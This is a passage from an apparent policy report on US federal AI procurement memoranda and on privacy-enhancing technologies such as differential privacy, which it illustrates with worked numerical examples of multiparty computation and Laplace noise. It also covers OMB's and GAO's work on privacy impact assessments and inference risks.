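On 3 April 2025, OMB rescinded M-24-18 and replaced it with M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). The new memorandum covered only solicitations issued at least 180 days later, so for about six months agencies could invite bids without following either memorandum's contract terms.

OMB kept most of the terms that protect the government as a customer. Agencies must still involve privacy officials early, test products on their own data, restrict vendors' use of government data and guard against dependence on one supplier. On paper, OMB widened the duty to monitor and evaluate, which now covers AI contracts in general. It also added a policy of buying American AI.

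OMB cut back more on the terms that helped the public. It removed the specific provisions on vendors' support for notices and appeals, 72-hour incident reports and test results for demographic groups. It replaced the detailed terms for biometrics and generative AI with a promise of "playbooks". Under M-24-18, a contract could not prohibit an agency from disclosing its test results, but M-25-22 protects only "internally disclosing" them. This small change matters for contestability because vendors can negotiate to keep the results secret from outsiders.

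In December 2025 OMB issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It carries out a Trump order requiring the language models that the government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask vendors for at least an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a summary of the model, system or data. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

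M-26-04 rests on a premise close to Mulligan and Bamberger's, that developers' choices can bring political values into government. But the president chose the values by order, whereas Mulligan and Bamberger wanted agencies to deliberate in public. Hickok (2026) criticised OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The second criticism is only partly fair, since agencies are supposed to add the new terms before they extend a contract. The Pentagon issued its own guidance in support of the order in October 2026 (Harper, 2026).

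The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, had gone further in late September with a standard contract clause that became mandatory on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that vendors must give notice within seven days of changes that materially increase bias or weaken safeguards. The government may suspend the use of language models at any time and may test them for, among other things, "unsolicited ideological content". Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reported that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people could interpret that phrase very differently.

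Industry kept complaining after the Biden rules. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia criticised an earlier draft of GSA's AI clause, and Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw it, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, welcomed many of the later changes but told Will that parts of the final clause could still deter technology companies from selling to the government.

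## Privacy-enhancing technologies and privacy reviews

OMB's rules on using and buying AI mostly left the privacy of personal data to older policies. Separately, the administration encouraged agencies to adopt privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), which are methods for analysing data while limiting what anyone learns about individuals. It also began to reconsider the privacy impact assessments that agencies write for systems that handle personal information. Mulligan had published on PETs before she joined the White House, and she spoke publicly for the review of the assessments.

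### How the main technologies work

Removing names from a dataset often fails to protect the people in it, because someone can match the remaining details with other sources. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategy to Advance Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing and Analytics* (2023) lists seven technologies that go further:

- Secure multiparty computation lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data.
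- Homomorphic encryption lets a computer analyse data that stay encrypted throughout.
- Federated learning trains a shared model where the data already are, such as on each hospital's own servers, and collects only the updates to the model.
- Trusted execution environments are protected areas of a processor that hide data from the rest of the machine.
- Zero-knowledge proofs let people prove a statement, such as that they are over 18, without revealing anything else.
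- Synthetic data are invented records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones.
- Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person.

The Boston Women's Workforce Council has used secure multiparty computation to measure the local gender pay gap. By 2021, 134 employers were contributing data on 156,000 employees without disclosing the underlying salaries.

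A simple example shows how this is possible. Two employers have payrolls of 500 and 300. The first splits its figure into 820 and −320, and the second into −150 and 450. One server adds the first pieces and gets 670, and another adds the second pieces and gets 130. The two totals add up to 800, the joint payroll, though neither server has seen either employer's figure.

The result can still reveal private information. With only two participants, each employer can subtract its own payroll from 800 and learn the other's. Secure computation protects a calculation's inputs, but limiting what the result reveals about people requires another method, such as differential privacy.

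### Differential privacy

Suppose a health office publishes the exact number of people in a small town who have diabetes. If the count rises from 120 to 121 in the week a woman moves to town, her neighbours can guess that she has diabetes, even though the office never published her name.

Differential privacy limits such guesses by making the published figure partly random. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. Let M be the random procedure that produces the published result, and S any set of possible results. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

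Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

One person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. The publisher chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives stronger protection.

For a count, the publisher usually adds noise drawn from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the publisher sets the distribution's scale to 1/ε, which makes the probability density of noise x proportional to e^(−ε|x|).

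If the office publishes 123, the noise was 3 if the true count is 120, and 2 if it is 121. The densities at those two values are proportional to e^(−3ε) and e^(−2ε), so the second is e^ε times the first. No other published figure can produce a larger ratio, because the two amounts of noise never differ in size by more than 1, so the method satisfies the definition.

| For a true count of 120 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
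|---|---|---|
| Largest possible ratio, e^ε | 2.72 | 1.11 |
| Average size of the error | 1 | 10 |
| Range that contains 95% of published figures | 117 to 123 | 90 to 150 |
| Highest confidence a neighbour can reach about the diagnosis, starting from 50% | 73% | 52.5% |

The stronger protection makes the average error ten times as large. An error of 30 hardly matters in a count of 120,000, but it makes a count of 12 useless. Small groups therefore lose the most accuracy, and they may be the groups officials know least about.

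Privacy losses add up, so ten releases about the same people at ε = 0.1 can reveal as much as one release at ε = 1. The publisher must also decide whether to protect a whole person or only a single record. If a hospital sets ε = 1 for each visit, a patient with ten visits has a guarantee of only ε = 10. The ratio is then e^10, or about 22,000, which is almost no protection, yet the hospital could truthfully call its system differentially private.

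In *Differential Privacy in Practice: Expose your Epsilons!* (2019), Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed a public registry in which organisations would disclose how they had set up their systems. Cynthia Dwork, a Harvard computer scientist, is one of the inventors of differential privacy. Choosing ε means deciding how much accuracy to give up for privacy, and outsiders cannot question that decision if they do not know the number. The proposal fits well with what Mulligan and Bamberger wrote about procurement in the same year.

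### The federal effort on PETs

OSTP's effort began before Mulligan arrived, when a committee of officials from many agencies started work on a national strategy in January 2022. That June, OSTP's *Request for Information on Advancing Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2022) asked the public about research needs, laws that might have to change, and risks, including misunderstandings of what the technologies guarantee. It drew 77 responses.

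The White House released the strategy on 30 March 2023, according to MeriTalk's *OSTP Unveils Strategy to Advance Data Privacy Tech*. The committee made nonbinding recommendations for a steering group, trials within agencies, technical standards, training, and clearer advice on how PETs fit existing privacy law. FedScoop had reported Mulligan's appointment only the month before, and the strategy does not list her among its chairs, writers or committee members. She may have seen a late draft, but most of the work was done before she joined.

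Executive Order 14110 turned some of these ideas into tasks with deadlines. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had 120 days to fund a research network on PETs and 240 days to look for places where agencies could use them. NIST had a year to write guidelines to help agencies judge whether differential privacy was protecting people.

NIST published a draft of its differential privacy guidelines on 11 December 2023, six weeks after the order, so its staff had probably started earlier. The final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues, came out on 6 March 2025. Only the draft existed at the October 2024 deadline, so the White House's claim that agencies had finished every first-year task on time depends on counting the draft.

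NIST explained the need for guidelines with the example of a vendor who promises that nobody can re-identify a person in a database. Differential privacy cannot guarantee this because it limits what an attacker can learn but does not eliminate it. A buyer would need to know at least the value of ε and whether it applies to a person or a record.

NSF funded the research network in February 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), the non-profit that runs it, launched it on 9 July with an online meeting of experts and a roundtable with officials at the White House. *FPF Launches Effort to Advance Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2024) describes a three-year project, funded by NSF and the Energy Department, to find out what prevents organisations from using PETs responsibly. FPF also planned a separate group for regulators.

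The announcement does not name the officials at the roundtable, and the order and the NIST guidelines do not credit Mulligan. She led OSTP's technology team and knew the field, so she was probably involved to some extent, but these documents do not show it.

### Revising privacy impact assessments

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires agencies to assess privacy risks before developing or buying an information system that will handle information that identifies people. The assessment covers how the agency will collect, store and share the information, and agencies generally have to publish the assessment. OMB issued its basic guidance on these assessments in 2003.

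The executive order required OMB to ask the public how privacy impact assessments could better address privacy risks, including those that AI makes worse. OMB published its request in the Federal Register (2024) on 30 January. OMB asked which AI risks agencies should consider, giving as examples the inferences a system makes, consent to the use of data, and AI that re-identifies people in anonymous records. It also asked how to avoid duplicating the AI impact assessments that it was about to require.

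Another question was about personal data that agencies buy. The 2003 guidance requires an agency to carry out an assessment when it systematically adds a purchased database to its own system, but not when its staff only occasionally look people up in a seller's database. That exception was easier to defend before data brokers held detailed records on most adults.

OMB consulted OSTP on the request, as the order required, and Richard Revesz, who ran OMB's regulatory office, signed it. Two weeks later, in her State of the Net keynote, Mulligan said it was "incredibly important" to update privacy impact assessments for AI. She urged the privacy professionals in the audience to respond to the request by the 1 April deadline. The speech does not show whether she helped write the request's questions.

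The order set a deadline for requesting comments but not for acting on them, and little came of the request. In *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that OMB officials had read the comments by November 2024 but had no plan yet for new guidance. They wanted to do more research and consult agencies further. As of January 2026, OMB had not given GAO an update.

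In October 2024, OMB followed up with a second request for comments, on how agencies collect, use and share purchased data (White House, *Protecting Privacy When Federal Agencies Use Commercially Available Information*, 2024).

### Inferences from other people's data

In her March 2024 interview with ACM, Mulligan described how an organisation can infer sensitive facts about a person from data with no direct link to that person, such as what friends share on a social network. She thought older rules could not fully address this privacy problem. Rules that give people control over their own data offer limited protection when the inference comes from someone else's data.

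Differential privacy does not solve this problem. Suppose a health study includes 1,000 people with the same unusual shopping habits, 800 of whom have diabetes. The researchers publish both counts with Laplace noise at ε = 1, so the published rate will usually be between about 79.5% and 80.5%. A life insurer then buys the shopping records of Marie, who was never in the study, finds that she has the same habits, and concludes that she has about an 80% chance of having diabetes.

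Differential privacy guarantees only that one person's data will make almost no difference to what others can conclude from a study. The study gave its participants this protection. Even if Marie had taken part, removing her data would have changed the true rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the insurer could have drawn almost the same conclusions without it. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan describe the purpose of differential privacy as learning about populations without learning specifically about the individuals in them.

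A smaller ε would not help much. At ε = 0.01, the average error in each count is 100, enough to obscure the pattern from doctors too, and a study a hundred times larger would reveal it again. Homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation would not help Marie either, because they would let the researchers find the same 80% without seeing anyone's records. She also could not withdraw from the study, because it held no data about her.

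One could reply that this is how statistics work, and that a ban on learning about groups would end medical research. That is a good argument against restricting the study, but a weaker defence of the insurer, who is using the result against a particular person and will be wrong about one in five people like her.

The safeguards therefore have to apply to what organisations do with an inference. A law could forbid insurers to use the inference, or require them to disclose it to Marie and let her correct it. Limits on selling shopping records would also help, because the insurer needed Marie's records to apply the pattern to her. These limits would help less in Mulligan's example, where friends supply the information. The notice and human review in M-24-10 would not have helped Marie, because OMB's rules bind federal agencies, not private insurers.

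The executive order's privacy section lists "the making of inferences about individuals" among the risks that AI may increase. Its two main remedies are privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) and privacy impact assessments. The assessments suit that risk better because they can require an agency to state what it intends to infer and how it will use the result. The technical work on PETs went ahead, but OMB did not revise the assessments.

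### Computing costs and false assurance

Some PETs also require a lot of computation. Analysing data under homomorphic encryption can take up to a million times as long as analysing unencrypted data, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026). At that rate, a one-second calculation would take more than 11 days. Other methods need much less computation, and many companies already use federated methods to train the predictive text on phones. GAO considers the technologies largely mature but notes that many organisations lack the staff to use them well.

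False assurance may be a worse problem than cost. When OSTP asked for public comments in June 2022, two of its officials, Macgillivray and deBlanc-Knowles, warned that PETs could provide "a false veneer of privacy". People might then share data they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The hospital that sets ε = 1 for each visit would be an example.

The national strategy adds that PETs can make a system harder to audit, because they restrict what anyone can see. This conflicts with contestability, which Mulligan had promoted in her work on procurement. Someone challenging a decision may need to know which data produced it, and an agency whose system hides those data may be unable to say. The strategy describes PETs as "not a complete solution" and calls for legal and policy safeguards around them.

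### What continued in 2025 and 2026

Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending its privacy instructions, but several of the technical projects continued. NIST finished its guidelines six weeks later. It had also announced a new testbed for PETs that January (NIST, 2025). The research network is planned to run for three years, until mid-2027.

In the administration's last month, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Privacy Research Strategy* (2025) set research priorities, including ways to reduce the privacy risks of AI. It lists past and current federal work, including a PETs laboratory run by NIST and the Census Bureau and an NSF programme to put privacy-preserving data sharing into practice. Mulligan is not among the officials it credits.

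The differential privacy registry that Mulligan proposed in 2019 now exists. In *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*, OpenDP, a Harvard project, credits the idea to her paper with Dwork and Kohli. *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) describes the registry's aims as shared learning and accountability. NIST's draft report on the registry, *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025), lists Mulligan among its 15 authors, though a December 2025 overview with the same title does not.

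Guidance for agencies has lagged behind. In January 2025, GAO convened 12 experts on AI and privacy, including Mulligan and Dwork. It did not attribute their comments to individuals. The panel recommended using PETs but cautioned that encryption does not address risks such as inference. GAO then compared OMB's guidance with ten challenges the panel identified, and found that the guidance fully addressed two and partly addressed the other eight. The guidance did not name any differential privacy tools that agencies could use, or explain how to cover AI in a privacy impact assessment. In March 2026, GAO recommended that OMB fill both gaps, through new guidance or by helping agencies share what they know. OMB did not comment on the report.
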